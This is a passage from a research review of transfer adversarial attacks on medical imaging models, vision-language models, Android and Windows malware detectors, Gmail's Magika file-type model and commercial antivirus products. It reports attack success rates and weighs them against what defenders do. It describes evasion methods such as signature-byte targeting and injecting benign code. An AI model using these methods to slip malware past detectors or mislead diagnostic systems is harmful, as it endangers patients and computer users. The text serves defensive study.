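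In one experiment, researchers computed a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, from 100,000 ordinary photographs and added it unchanged to every medical image. This method suits an attacker who can't prepare a separate change for each patient. The pattern's magnitude was 4% of the average image's for skin images and chest X-rays and 8% for OCT scans. Against Inception-v3, it changed the label of about 80% of skin images, 50% of chest X-rays and 40 to 60% of OCT scans.

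The seemingly modest figure for X-rays is close to the worst possible outcome. Half of the test patients had pneumonia, and the pattern made the model call nearly everyone normal. It could not change the label of the healthy half, because the model already called their X-rays normal. When Minagi and colleagues deliberately aimed for "normal", the model gave 97.6% of X-rays that label, compared with 55.7% when they added random noise of the same size.

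Attacks aimed at a particular disease were less reliable. With one such pattern, Inception-v3 labelled 97.1% of skin images as melanoma, but VGG-16 labelled only 10.5% that way, about as many as with random noise. Patterns made from the victim model's own training images worked on both networks.

Minagi and colleagues then trained Inception-v3 from random weights. Even with a pattern twice as large, attacks made from photographs now changed only 50.0% of labels for skin images and 22.2% for X-rays. For OCT scans they changed 75.3%, about the same as a pattern made from OCT scans. Pretraining therefore accounts for part of the weakness, but a network never trained on ImageNet can also be vulnerable to these attacks.

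The attacker in this study had no medical images but had the victim model's parameters, so these were white-box attacks. Minagi and colleagues argue that many medical models are open source, and that an attacker might estimate the parameters of others from the public networks those models started from. They did not test whether parameters can be estimated this way.

### When the public ancestor is the surrogate

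*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who also lacks the victim's parameters. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a public network that outlines objects in images, and developers have fine-tuned it for uses that include outlining organs and tumours in scans. The attacker has the public SAM but doesn't know the victim's task or the private data its developer used.

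SAM's encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers called features, and its decoder turns the features into outlines. Developers usually adjust the encoder and train a new decoder from scratch, so Xia and colleagues ignore the decoder. They alter an image until the public encoder's features are far from those of the original, hoping this will also mislead the adjusted encoder. The attack needs no labels, so it doesn't matter whether the two models' classes overlap.

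Fine-tuning still makes the attack harder because it changes the gradients. The cosine between the gradients of the public and private encoders, the measure Demontis and colleagues use, may be well below 1. To compensate, Xia and colleagues begin each attack from a pattern that already disturbs the public encoder on most ordinary images, and they add noise while computing the gradient so that the result depends less on the encoder's exact weights. They report that the attack misled a variety of models fine-tuned from SAM. A badly drawn outline could lead to a wrong diagnosis if a doctor used it to measure a tumour.

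The same arrangement exists outside imaging. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) builds attacks on public encoders for EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain, and tests them on private models derived from those encoders. Many products can be built on one public encoder, so a weakness in it may spread to all of them, even if every developer keeps their data and parameters secret.

### Pathology models from different developers

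An attacker has an advantage when the victim model is derived from the surrogate. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also attacked models with a different origin from the surrogate. Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on huge numbers of microscope images, and other developers build diagnostic tools on their features. The study used seven public models, all vision transformers, some from the same developer and others with separate origins.

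For each foundation model, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort patches of bowel tissue into nine types. They then used 900 patches to compute one universal perturbation that pushed a single model's features as far as possible from their original values. The computation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

A perturbation built on the model UNI2-h cut that model's accuracy to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also cut the accuracy of two models from other developers, Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise within the same size limit had almost no effect on any of the seven models, so the perturbation's size alone can't explain these drops.

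Transfer depended on keeping the attack from fitting UNI2-h too closely. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues hid random parts of the images and left the network's attention mechanism out of the gradient. Without these measures, the attack did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. The same overfitting makes many-step attacks transfer badly between ordinary image networks. Computing the perturbation on several models in turn spread the damage more evenly across the remaining models.

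The attacker's 900 patches came from the same public collection used to train the simple classifiers, although the test patches came from 50 other patients. When Wang and colleagues added the same perturbation to images of six kinds of tumour from another collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. An attack prepared on one kind of tissue therefore still worked on others, but much less well.

The perturbation budget was also large, at 20 on the 0–255 scale, which is almost 8% of the range and about eight times what Bortsova and colleagues allowed. Wang and colleagues call the altered patches almost indistinguishable from the originals, but Bortsova and colleagues began to notice changes in lymph node patches at much smaller budgets. A test with pathologists who didn't know which patches had been altered could settle whether the changes are noticeable.

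Wang and colleagues attacked only public encoders, with a simple classifier on top that worked on single patches. They think their results mean that an attacker could compromise even proprietary diagnostic systems. However, a hospital's system combines thousands of patches from one slide, and an attacker would have to alter many of them. Wang and colleagues expect the damage to carry over to whole slides but have not yet tested this.

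### Models that describe scans in words

Some newer systems answer questions about a scan or draft a report instead of choosing from a list. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six such vision-language models in *When Background Matters*. Two were medical, two were general models that anyone can download, and two were the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced.

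The surrogates were four public versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and none was a medical model. For each scan, the attacker chose a false but believable diagnosis, then altered the image to move the surrogates' features towards it. The attacker changed only the background, away from the part a doctor would examine, and the changes also drew the surrogates' attention to the background. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

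Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models were trained on, so the data overlap in this study is unknown. The 1,000 test images came from public or widely shared collections, and the victim models may have been trained on some of them. With free text, there is also no list of labels to compare.

Ghosh and colleagues scored the attacks by having a GPT-4 model compare the victim's answers to the original and altered scans and rate the shift in diagnosis from 0 to 1. The average for chest X-rays was 0.80 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision, 0.73 and 0.71 for the two downloadable general models, 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 for MedVLM-R1, the other medical model. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee resistance, since the two medical models had the highest and lowest scores. Ghosh and colleagues credit the resistance of Gemini and MedVLM-R1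 to their step-by-step reasoning, but the six models differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

These scores don't measure attack success in the same way as the earlier experiments. A language model may describe the same scan somewhat differently after a harmless change, so the scores need to be compared with those for scans with random noise added. The ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are labeled "predicted", so it is unclear whether anyone measured them.

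The budget affected the results, as it did for Bortsova and colleagues. Across all types of scan, the score for the general model Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.43 at 4/255 to 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.74 at 16/255. At the largest budget, three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 on average, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes in a readable image and 5 means no visible difference. These ratings suggest that a doctor looking at the scan would sometimes notice something wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible.

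## Experiments on malware classifiers

An X-ray with altered pixels is still an image, but a small change to a program can break it. Many malware classifiers also take as input a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests or the number of functions a program imports, instead of the file itself. A feature-space attack on these classifiers therefore produces only another list of features, not a modified program.

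### From features back to a file

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury et al., 2019) formally describes the gap between changing a file's features and changing the file itself. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns a file $z$ into a list of numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. A gradient attack finds a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier label $x + \delta$ benign. The attacker then needs a working file with exactly those features, and usually has no way to compute one. Many files can share the same features, and many lists match no file. For example, a list might specify 12.4 imported functions, which is impossible in a real program. An Android app normally needs a permission to send text messages, so a list that includes the sending code without the permission describes an app that doesn't work.

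Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that anyone designing an attack on real files should specify:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change. Adding code is often possible where removing it is not.
- The altered file must still do what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.
- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
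- The change must survive any processing that happens before classification, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Some earlier attacks met one condition but not another. In one, the attacker only added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a defender could detect and discard unused permissions.

Adding one feature tends to bring in others. Code that calls a function needs valid inputs and supporting code, and the classifier may count those as features. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, $\eta$, so the attacker ends up with $x + \delta + \eta$ instead of $x + \delta$. Suppose a detector gives a file a score of 0.5 and flags everything above zero. A change worth −0.7 would lower the score to −0.2, and the detector would not flag the file. If the supporting code adds features worth +0.3, the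 score is 0.1 and the detector still flags the file. Side effects can also help the attacker, but nobody can calculate them reliably in advance.

Two theorems connect feature-space and problem-space attacks. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real files impose. Such a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack only if the attacker can also set every feature to any permitted value by making a valid change to the file. This is true of pixels but rarely of software, so a successful feature-space attack does not prove that any working file could achieve the same result.

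Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, points out that a detector may correctly flag every working version of a malicious program, and that even where an evasive version exists, no fixed number of attempts is sure to find it. Rullo ran 11 published attack methods against one detector, using five files from each of 57 malware families and a limited number of steps. Ten of the methods failed to produce an evasive version for 44% to 99% of the files, and the other failed for 3.5%. Rullo did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, so the true failure rates may be higher.

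### Testing whether the file still works

Researchers often test poorly whether altered malware still works. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that most of the checks covered only whether the altered app could be put back together, installed or opened. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally after its malicious part has stopped working. Scano and colleagues instead recorded and compared what the original and altered apps did while running.

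Scano and colleagues are especially critical of attacks that copy whole components from harmless apps into malicious ones. These attacks add many side-effect features, and the resulting apps often can't be built. Pierazzi and colleagues used this technique, which Scano and colleagues rate as producing a low share of working apps. Counting broken apps as successes overstates the danger, but stricter testing doesn't eliminate it. Scano and colleagues developed an attack with smaller changes that passed their stricter test, and they report that it also roughly halved detections by commercial scanners.

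Some detectors run a program and record what it does, which creates a further gap between features and files. *Tarallo* (2025) reports separate experiments on whether an altered record of the program's system calls fools the classifier, and whether a modified program, when run again, produces behaviour that fools it.

### A test of 1,764 pairings

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between Android detectors on a much larger scale, using 224,965 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They randomly split the apps from each of two training years, 2021 and 2022, into halves, and trained surrogates on one half and victims on the other. As in the zero-overlap tests by Richards and colleagues, the surrogates and victims shared no training examples, but their training data came from the same source. An attacker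 targeting a vendor that trains on a private collection could not count on such a close match.

The surrogate and the victim were each one of seven kinds of classifier, from a simple linear model to neural networks. Each used one of three feature sets, with 379, 10,000 or 11,912 features, and data from one of the two years. This gave 42 possible surrogates and 42 possible victims, or 1,764 pairings. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with new random splits.

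Their attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters, training data or scores, but can submit versions of each malicious file to the victim up to 20 times and learn whether it classifies them as malicious or benign. Because the attack uses queries, though only a few, its results don't apply to the no-query setting.

The attack software, also called REPLICANT, is first trained on the surrogate by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the file. It receives a large reward when a file passes as benign and a small penalty for every addition and every detection. It learns a strategy that chooses the next step from the file's current features and can be applied to new files. McFadden and colleagues compared this with the ordinary transfer attack, in which the attacker takes samples that fooled the surrogate and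 uses them unchanged on the victim.

The table shows the share of malicious samples that the victim labelled benign.

| Difference between surrogate and victim | Reused strategy, up to 20 queries | Average queries per sample | Reused finished samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data only** | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| **Data from different years** | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| **Architecture** | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
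| **Feature set** | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| **Year, architecture and feature set** | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| **All 1,764 pairings** | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The first row is close to the best case for an outsider. The surrogate shares the target's architecture and features, and its training data come from the same market and year. Finished samples still failed about 40% of the time. A different architecture lowered the success rate by another 15 points, and further differences had little effect.

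Training the two models on data from different years made no difference on average. This is a weak test of temporal drift, though, because the two years were adjacent and all the apps came from one market.

A change of feature set hurt the reused strategy more than a change of architecture did. If the victim uses the small set of 379 features, many of the attacker's additions don't affect any feature it measures. If the surrogate uses the small set and the victim a large one, the attacker has learned to influence only a small part of what the victim measures. The average for all pairings is fairly low because 1,008 of them, well over half, combine different architectures with different feature sets.

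Some victims were much harder to fool than average. When everything differed, the strategy succeeded 41.1% of the time against a detector that was itself trained by reinforcement learning, and finished samples succeeded only 4.2% of the time.

### How much the surrogate contributed

McFadden and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that randomly chose what to add and when to submit, which required no training on a surrogate. Across all pairings, it succeeded on 59.4% of samples within 20 queries, compared with 78.8% for the learned strategy. Training on the surrogate therefore raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. When only the training data differed, random choice succeeded on 62.6% of samples, and the learned strategy did 34 points better.

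Mao and colleagues similarly found that random patterns fooled commercial image services more often than computed attacks did. An attacker with 20 attempts and a large supply of harmless code can get many files past these detectors without a good surrogate. Three earlier attacks that McFadden and colleagues adapted to the same rules did little better than chance, with success rates from 56.6% to 65.2%. Those attacks use the surrogate's confidence score to choose their changes, and that score is a poor guide when the victim is a different kind of model.

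The better transfer method also depends on the number of attempts. On average, the reused strategy overtook finished samples within three queries. An attacker with a single attempt, like the one Richards and colleagues describe, might do better with a finished sample, and should expect a success rate nearer 43% than 79%. A malware author who can test files on a purchased copy of the product is much closer to the setting of the reused strategy, which allows repeated queries.

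### What the detectors missed without an attack

McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that every classifier in the comparison had correctly detected. This keeps ordinary classification errors out of the success rate, which several of the image studies failed to do, but it also hides how many malicious apps evaded detection without an attack.

Detectors trained on half of the 2021 data missed 35.6% of the malicious apps in the other half. Without updates, temporal drift alone raised the miss rate to 63.8% for malicious apps from 2022, 86.6% for those from 2023 and 95.0% for those from 2024.

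Of 1,000 malicious apps from 2022, the average detector would miss 638 and catch 362. If the attack then worked on 78.8% of those 362, the detector would catch only 77. This estimate is rough, because the apps that all the classifiers detect may be easier or harder to disguise than the rest.

Drift also made the attack more effective. Averaged over all pairings, the learned strategy succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the victim's training year, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later.

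These rates also depend on what counts as malware. In the main experiment, an app counted as malicious if at least two of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues required four, the detectors missed fewer unaltered apps from 2022 (46.9%), but the attack's overall success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They suggest that clearer labels produce better surrogates, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the random version uses no surrogate and its success rose even more, from 59.4% to 81.8%. The victims or the test apps must also have become easier targets.

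The most serious doubt is whether the altered apps could be built and would still work. McFadden and colleagues worked out beforehand how each piece of harmless code affects the features, and excluded pieces that would conflict with one another. They then scored each altered app from those effects, without building and running it. The pieces come from the same line of research that Scano and colleagues criticise for producing apps that often can't be built. The 78.8% is thus the share of apps that would get past the detector if they could be built and still worked, and it is unknown how many meet that condition.

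### An attack on thirty numbers

Even so, McFadden and colleagues limited their attacker to additions that exist as real code, whereas *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sets no such limit. Its experiment is very different from those in the table above, though its success rate of 52.9% looks middling beside them.

Alevcan and colleagues attacked a random forest that classified Windows programs by 30 features, including file size, the number of imported functions and whether the file had a digital signature. They took 9,693 training files and 1,195 test files from the public EMBER collection. Their surrogate was a small neural network trained on the labels that the random forest gave to the training files. An attacker would therefore first have to obtain the random forest's answers for thousands of files, although Alevcan and colleagues describe the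 attack as needing no access to the target model. The attack does not fit the no-query setting, and it needs far more answers than the 20 per file that McFadden and colleagues allowed.

Alevcan and colleagues then applied FGSM and PGD to the features. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.15 standard deviations. FGSM reached its best result, 52.9%, at this limit, while PGD never exceeded 45.2%. They conclude that PGD overfits the surrogate, as researchers had already found with images.

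The attack produced no files, and some of the feature changes it allowed are impossible in a real program. For example, a program either has a signature or doesn't, so that feature can't move by a fraction of a standard deviation. Alevcan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on transfer, but it is an upper bound only for changes of up to 0.15 standard deviations. A malware author can often make a file much larger without harming it, which might move some features far beyond that limit.

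The 52.9% is the share of all test files that the victim misclassified during the attack, but it had already misclassified 11.8% of them before the attack. About half of the files were benign, and a malware author gains nothing when a detector flags a harmless program. The share of malicious files that the victim missed is a more useful measure. It rose from 10.7% before the attack to 52.5% during it, an increase of about 42 points. The similarity between 52.5% and 52.9% is a coincidence.

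### Detectors that adapt to drift

Antivirus vendors keep retraining their detectors, so the model an attacker targets may have changed since the surrogate was built. New malware can also differ greatly from old. In the Windows collection used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

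Li and colleagues studied a detector designed for this situation. It converts each file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Every month, it combines an older set of labelled files with 500 new ones and learns to represent both in a similar way. They trained one ordinary version and eight that also learned from attacked inputs, then tested each on the following month's files.

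The experiment used two attacks. The first, white-box PGD, changes the pixels of the image and doesn't produce a working file. The second, MalGuise, changes the structure of the program while preserving its behaviour, and uses the detector's score to guide its search. The experiment measures whether a defence against one attack also works against another. It doesn't measure transfer between models, because neither attack uses a surrogate. The table gives averages over five months and three false-alarm rates (0.5%, 1% and 2%).

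| Training of the detector | Success of PGD at 8/255 | Success of MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| **With PGD on old and new files** | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| **With MalGuise on new files** | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| **With MalGuise on old and new files** | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. The PGD-trained version in the table did slightly better against MalGuise than the ordinary detector, but the difference is small compared with the month-to-month variation, and the other PGD-trained versions let through between 11.6% and 15.0%. PGD changes every pixel a little, whereas MalGuise changes a few places in the file, and the detector apparently learned to resist only the kind of change it was trained on.

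Protection against PGD didn't even extend to a larger budget, which an attacker is free to use. A version trained at 2/255 let through 3.2% of attacked files at that budget, but 75.9% at 8/255.

MalGuise's low success rate against the ordinary detector is also specific to this design. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think that converting files to images and aligning old files with new ones weakens the effect of small, local changes.

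The attacks used only malware that all nine versions had detected, which made the comparison fair but left small samples. At the strictest false-alarm rate, one month had only 54 such files. The weakest version caught less than a third of malware, so these files were also the easiest to detect, and the attacks' success rates may be too low for malware in general.

### Resistance to new attacks and new files

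Resistance to one attack can carry over to another when the two are more alike. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against white-box versions of their own attack and an earlier one, both of which add code from the same collection. Detectors trained against the earlier attack still let through 62.4% of the new attack's samples. Those trained against the new attack let through 9.9% of its samples and 16.3% of the earlier attack's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the better result to the greater variety of samples that their software produces while it is learning.

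The protection depended on the attacker using code that the defender had trained with. In another test, the defender trained with only half of the available pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. Real attackers can keep finding new harmless code to copy, so a defender would have to keep retraining.

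Updating a detector for new malware doesn't give it this protection either. McFadden and colleagues followed detectors for three years and measured their F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Monthly updates raised the average score from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100, but the attack that used only yes-or-no answers still succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 93.9% without updates. When the monthly updates also included newly attacked samples, the F1 score was 49.0 and the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time.

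That last figure is too favourable to the defender. The attacker used one strategy, learned at the start, for all three years, while the defender retrained every month. A malware author whose files stopped getting through would learn a new strategy on a newer surrogate.

A stock of finished files can lose its value even sooner, as Rullo found with MalConv. He had designed a quick way to retrain the network for new malware families with very few known examples. It adjusts only the last layer, using artificial feature lists that lie between harmless software and the new family. None of these lists corresponds to a real file, but the defender needs only training examples, not working malware.

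Rullo then gave the retrained versions 1,961 altered files that had fooled the original detector, and they caught 1,886 of them, or 96%. The original was about as good a surrogate as an outsider could hope for, since it differed from the retrained versions only in the last layer. However, the files may have only just fooled the original, because an attack counted as successful once the detector's malware score fell below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues' work suggests that going further past the surrogate's boundary makes transfer more likely.

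Retraining also increased false alarms. The original detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless files, while the retrained versions flagged between 1% and 8%. At 8%, a computer with 10,000 harmless programs would have 800 false alarms. Part of the apparent resistance to transferred files came from the retrained detectors' greater tendency to flag any file as malicious.

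## Tests against deployed malware scanners

Most of these experiments attacked one model at a time, but a commercial scanner puts each file through several checks. Vendors disclose little about these checks, but Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer the usual sequence from what vendors have published. The scanner first compares the file with signatures, which are mostly byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware. This takes hundredths of a second. A trained model then examines the file without running it (static analysis), which takes a fraction of a second. In dynamic analysis, the scanner runs the file in an isolated environment and watches what it does. This can take several seconds, so vendors try to reserve it for files that the earlier checks can't settle.

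An attacker who fools one component has not necessarily defeated the system. Suppose an altered file has a 90% chance of fooling the static model and a 50% chance of passing each of two other checks. If these chances are independent, the file passes all three checks 22.5% of the time. In practice they may not be independent. For example, if the scanner skips dynamic analysis whenever the static model is confident that a file is benign, a file that gets a confident benign verdict from the static model also avoids dynamic analysis.

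### Cylance in 2019

This difference was central to a dispute over an early product test. In July 2019, two researchers at the Sydney company Skylight Cyber announced a "universal bypass" for CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They had analysed the product's own model and found that it was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular video game. Adding a fixed set of text to a malicious file usually made the model classify it as benign. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their success rates as 100% for the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger set of 384.

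The researchers did not need a surrogate or a gradient, because they could study the victim model itself. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied within days that the bypass was not universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product also had defences for memory and scripts. These statements are consistent with the researchers' figures, which describe the model's verdicts. BlackBerry did not say how often the other defences would have stopped the altered files.

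The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published text from working, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

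### Gmail's file-type model

Running every scanner on every attachment would take too much computation for Gmail. It first looks for signatures, then identifies the file's type, and then sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner. One tool it uses to identify types is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released publicly. According to *Magika* (2024), the tool sends Microsoft Office scanners several million files a day that they would not otherwise have received. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find PDF malware.

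Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested how easily an attacker could cause such a mistake. All worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they had the Gmail team's permission. They suspected that Gmail used the exact model Google had published, and sent files through Gmail to confirm it. An attacker could therefore download the model's parameters and carry out a white-box attack.

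Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and assigns the file one of 113 types. Nasr and colleagues took ten files of each type from Magika's test set and searched for the fewest byte changes that would produce a wrong type. When the changes were allowed to break the file, five bytes were enough in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word, and changed only bytes that can be altered without damaging the file. With that limit, 13 bytes were enough in 90% of cases, which is less than 1% of what Magika reads.

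These percentages count files that Magika labelled wrongly, not malware that Gmail delivered. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the attack on the whole pipeline with a single PDF. They picked a malicious one that popular antivirus programs did not detect, so that Gmail's signatures would probably miss it too. They also had to alter the file to get past Gmail's file-name rules and its older tools for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered it to another of their accounts.

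One delivered file proves that the weakness was real but doesn't establish a success rate. Nasr and colleagues also don't report how Gmail handled the same PDF with the other alterations but without the bytes aimed at Magika, so it is hard to tell how much fooling Magika contributed. The other alterations have a drawback for the attacker, because some recipients' computers might not be able to open the file.

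### A private model instead of the public one

The obvious remedy was to give Gmail a private version of Magika that differed from the public one, so that an attacker would need a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of making the private version differ, each against an attacker with one surrogate model and an attacker with many. An attacker with many surrogates looks for a change to a file that fools all of them, hoping it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one model.

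| How the private model differs | Attack built on one surrogate | Attack built on many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| **New random seed** | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Close to a white-box attack |
| **Different architecture** | Less successful than with the same architecture | More successful, but with no guarantee |
| **Reads different parts of the file** | Much less successful | Above 90% success with enough surrogates (up to 4,096) |
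| **Gradients trained to differ from the public model's** | Less successful | Far fewer changed bytes needed for 90% success |

The fourth defence applies gradient alignment directly. Google would retrain the public model to stay accurate while making the cosine between its gradients and the private model's as small as possible. Attacks computed on the public model would then point in the wrong direction for the private model. But an attacker who knows about this defence can retrain the public model many times in the same way and attack all the versions together.

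With adversarial training, the private model resisted attacks that changed no more bytes than the training allowed for, but it nearly always failed against attacks that changed more. Its accuracy on unaltered files also fell, from 99% to 97% when training allowed for ten changed bytes and to below 90% when it allowed for fifteen. Gmail handles so many files that even a small loss of accuracy would affect many users.

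Nasr and colleagues gave their simulated attacker Magika's architecture and training code, the full list of 113 types, and 20 million files collected from VirusTotal and GitHub by the method that Magika's developers had used. The surrogate so had the same classes as Magika, and its training data came from nearly the same distribution. Few outsiders could match these resources. Ponte and colleagues, for example, left out the larger malware collections because obtaining the files required paid access to VirusTotal. The 35% for a single surrogate therefore reflects a favourable case, and Richards and colleagues' attacker, who knows neither the data nor the labels, should expect less.

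### The secret key

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the neural network. It borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. Full AES scrambles each block at least ten times, and a network could learn almost nothing from the result. Gmail's version splits the 1,536-byte input into 96 blocks and scrambles each one only once. The same block always gives the same result, so a network trained on scrambled files can still learn to recognise PDFs.

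An attacker without the key can train surrogates only with other keys. The victim scrambles the same bytes differently from a surrogate, so a change to the file that pushes the surrogate towards a wrong type alters the victim's input in a different way. The two models' gradients with respect to the original file should therefore be poorly aligned, even if the models share an architecture and training files.

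Nasr and colleagues tested this with an attacker who trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key and random seed, and fooled all of them at once. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded on 20% of files. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail. Accuracy fell only a little with one round of scrambling but considerably with more. They suspect the network stays accurate after one round because file types differ so clearly, and they don't know whether the defence would suit a task with subtler patterns.

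The limit of 50 bytes is the weakest part of this result, because most common formats have room for more than 1,000 bytes of harmless changes near the beginning. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could change more. When they changed many bytes at random, the defended model also made mistakes, much as large random patterns fooled the commercial image services. Querying the private model directly worked better than relying on transfer, and an attacker who stole both the key and the parameters could run a white-box attack.

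Nasr and colleagues make the narrower claim that, with the defence in place, downloading the public model no longer helps an attacker fool the private one. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader one.

### Eleven antivirus products

Magika's design and labels were public. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attacked 11 antivirus products without using knowledge of their internals. Ten were commercial, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET, Avast and McAfee, and one, ClamAV, was open source. The study used 241,070 Windows files, about half malicious and half benign, and trained its surrogate models on five-sixths of them.

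Each product returned only "malicious" or "benign", but Yang and colleagues could query it as often as they liked. For every malicious file that a product detected, they submitted altered copies to find out which bytes the verdict depended on. This took an average of about 67 queries per file. If that average applies to each product separately, they would have submitted about 6.7 million queries per product for the 100,478 malicious training files.

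Yang and colleagues then trained one surrogate for each product to reproduce the product's verdict and mark the bytes behind it. On test files, the surrogates' verdicts matched the products' 97.4% of the time on average, with a minimum of 95.8%. They used these surrogates to guide three attacks, then tested the altered files on the real products.

| Attack guided by the surrogate | Average share of files that evaded the product | Range across the 11 products | Altered files that still worked |
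|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding content from harmless programs** | 9.4% | 1.8% to 35.6% | 44 of 48 |
| **Rewriting the program's structure (MalGuise)** | 20.9% | 5.3% to 55.2% | 39 of 48 |
| **Changing only the regions marked by the surrogate** | 83.8% | 75.0% to 92.5% | 44 of 48 |

The first two methods are general ones from earlier research and used only the surrogate's verdicts. The third also used the surrogate's predictions about which bytes mattered. All three were transfer attacks because they altered the test files using the surrogate, without querying the product. But building the surrogate used for the 83.8% result took millions of earlier queries, which an attacker in the no-query setting could not make.

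### Why agreement doesn't ensure transfer

A surrogate and a product can agree on most files simply because both are usually right. The surrogate for Ikarus, one of the 11 products, labelled 96.6% of the test files correctly, and Ikarus labelled 97.0% correctly. They can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so even if they never mislabelled the same file, they would disagree on 6.4% of the files and agree on 93.6%. Their actual agreement was 98.4%, which is not much higher.

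Shared accuracy doesn't always explain why a surrogate agrees with the product it copies. F-Prot classified only 66% of the files correctly, yet its surrogate agreed with it on 98%, so the surrogate had learned many of F-Prot's errors. But the two general attacks evaded F-Prot only 6% and 22% of the time, so a surrogate can evidently copy a product's mistakes on ordinary files without being very useful for attacking it.

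Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the products detect malware. Suppose a product flags every file that contains a certain 12-byte sequence. A surrogate may instead learn that such files tend to have an unusual structure and few imported functions. The two will agree on nearly all ordinary files. If an attacker adds harmless content until the surrogate classifies the file as benign, the product will still flag it because the 12 bytes remain. Changing one of those bytes may make the product miss the file while hardly affecting the surrogate's output.

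Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. For 93% of the malicious files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. Because ClamAV's signatures are public, they could also check whether they had found the right bytes. They located the matching signature in 96.6% of the files, and in 97.4% of those, the bytes they had found overlapped with it.

The general attacks may also have had low rates because some of them failed on the surrogate itself. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of those files fooled the surrogate. In a separate test with similar kinds of changes, their surrogates still detected 89.9% of the altered malware, compared with about 60% for simpler surrogates. Measuring transfer alone would require counting only the files that fooled the surrogate.

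### What the product test leaves out

Yang and colleagues tested only static scanning, with the products' default settings. A customer's computer might still stop an altered file when it runs, or send it to the vendor for closer analysis. They also left out files larger than 1 MB and concentrated on malware whose detection depended on few bytes, which may have favoured simpler cases. The training and test files came from the same collections, so the surrogates had probably been trained on close relatives of many test files.

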